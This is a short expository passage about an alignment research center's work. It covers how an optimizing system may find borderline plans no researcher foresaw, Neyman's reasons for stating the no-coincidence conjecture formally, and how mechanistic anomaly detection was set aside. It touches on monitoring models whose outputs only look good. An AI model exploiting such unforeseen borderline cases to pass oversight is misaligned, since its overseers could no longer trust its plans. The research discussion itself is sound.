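The owner can avoid having to settle borderline cases by rejecting any plan whose outcome is unclear, but only if she can recognize which cases are borderline. The system searches through many plans for the ones that look best, so it may find borderline cases that no researcher has thought of.

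Without a definition, researchers also cannot prove that a method works. They can say only that they have looked for counterexamples and found none. Neyman gives a related reason for stating the no-coincidence conjecture formally. Not all researchers share the Center's intuition about explanations, and an informal claim is hard to argue about. He writes that the Center might change its research direction if someone refuted the conjecture.

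According to the *Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has managed to turn mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the Center has mostly put it aside while it tries to understand why models perform well in training.
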